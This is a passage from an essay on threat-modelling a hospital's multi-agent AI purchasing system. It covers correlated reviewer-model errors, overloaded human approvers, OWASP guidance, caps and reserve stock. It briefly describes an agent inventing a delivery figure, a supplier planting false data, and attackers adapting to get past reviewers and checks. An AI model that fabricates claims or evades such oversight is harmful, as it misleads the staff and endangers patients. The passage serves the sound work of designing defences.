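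Other results count against choosing reviewers by model family. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A second stage helped most when its errors differed most from the first judge's, regardless of family. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' internal activations, that share rose slightly.

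Their formula shows why the effect is small. If two reviewers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of errors, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

About 60 faulty plans a month reach review at the hospital. If each of the two reviewers misses 30% of them and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.36, both miss 16.6%, which leads to about 4.0 bad orders a month. Using a second reviewer from a different model family lowers ρ to 0.26 and bad orders to 3.5. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but using a second reviewer that misses only 15% lowers bad orders to 2.5. On these figures, the hospital should choose the more accurate second reviewer over the one from a different model family.

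Giving the second reviewer its own search also helps, because it can find evidence the first reviewer never had. This restores some independence even if both reviewers run on the same model, but less than it appears to if their searches lead to pages that rely on the same source.

### Human approval

A pharmacist can phone the supplier, which none of the five agents can do. But 10,000 jobs a month is about 455 each working day. If she has an hour a day for approvals, she can spend about eight seconds on each. By the hospital's estimates, only 18 of the 10,000 plans, fewer than one a day, contain a material false claim that the reviewer missed. After weeks of sound plans, she has little reason to expect an error.

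OWASP describes attackers who overwhelm human reviewers with requests (T10), but ordinary growth can also overwhelm them. OWASP's guide gives conflicting advice on approval. One part requires explicit approval whenever an agent uses a tool for a financial or medical function, which would include every order at the hospital. Another part recommends automating low-risk approvals and keeping people for high-impact decisions.

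The second approach is more practical here. If the hospital sent the pharmacist only 200 orders a month, she would have more than six minutes for each, but the choice of orders would matter a great deal. OWASP suggests using AI trust scores to prioritise the queue, but an agent can be confident about an invented figure. The hospital could instead select orders by facts that ordinary software can check, such as a drug with no substitute, an unusually large quantity or a delivery time without a source.

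OWASP also suggests giving reviewers short AI-written explanations. These save time, but a summary such as "ordered for day 25, delivery takes 5 days" would leave the pharmacist as badly informed as the reviewer agent. She needs to see the supplier's page, or a clear statement that no page listed a delivery time.

### Limits on what an error can do

Some errors will get through, so the hospital should also limit the damage. Since cancelling a late order doesn't recover the lost days, the protection has to come earlier.

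A cautious default would do this. For example, the purchasing software could assume 30 days whenever a delivery time has no source. With stock due to run out on day 30, it would order immediately, and the supplies would arrive on day 25, five days early instead of 20 days late. The hospital would pay for storage and might throw away some expired stock, so it might use this rule only for items that patients can't do without.

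Spare stock also protects against errors that come with a convincing source. An extra 20 days of a critical drug would exactly cover the mistake in the example, whether the researcher invented the figure or a dishonest supplier planted it. The hospital wouldn't have to detect the error first. But if the false figure stays in memory, the next order will also be late, and the hospital may not have rebuilt its reserve by then.

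For other actions, a team can restrict the agent directly. It can cap what the buyer may spend in a day, delay large payments so that someone can cancel them, or let agents delete files only from a copy. OWASP also recommends giving an agent access to a tool only while it needs it. These limits are easier to test than an agent's judgement, because it is clear whether a payment exceeds the cap.

### When to redo the threat model

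The estimates and safeguards fit the system that the team analysed. The hospital's analyst should go back to the four questions after any of these changes:

- **A new model, prompt or tool.** Error rates may change, and so may correlations. If a vendor quietly moves both reviewers to the same model, their joint misses could rise even if each reviewer gets better.
- **A new agent, memory store or outside service.** The map needs new arrows, including routes that carry information indirectly.
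- **New suppliers or products.** If more pages lack a delivery time, the researcher will have more gaps to fill.
- **More authority.** A buyer that used to draft orders and now places them makes the same false claim more harmful.
- **More orders with the same staff.** The pharmacist's catch rate at 200 orders a month doesn't apply at 2,000.
- **A new safeguard, or the removal of one.** A checker can fail too. In Jamshidi's experiments, false claims were most common when the checker itself was biased, and other agents may check less once they can rely on it.
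- **Signs of an attacker.** Rates measured on accidental errors no longer apply to claims that someone is adapting to get past the checks.
- **A surprise.** If a bad order arrives by a route that isn't on the map, or the monthly count leaves the predicted range, the team should look for the missing assumption before it adjusts the numbers.
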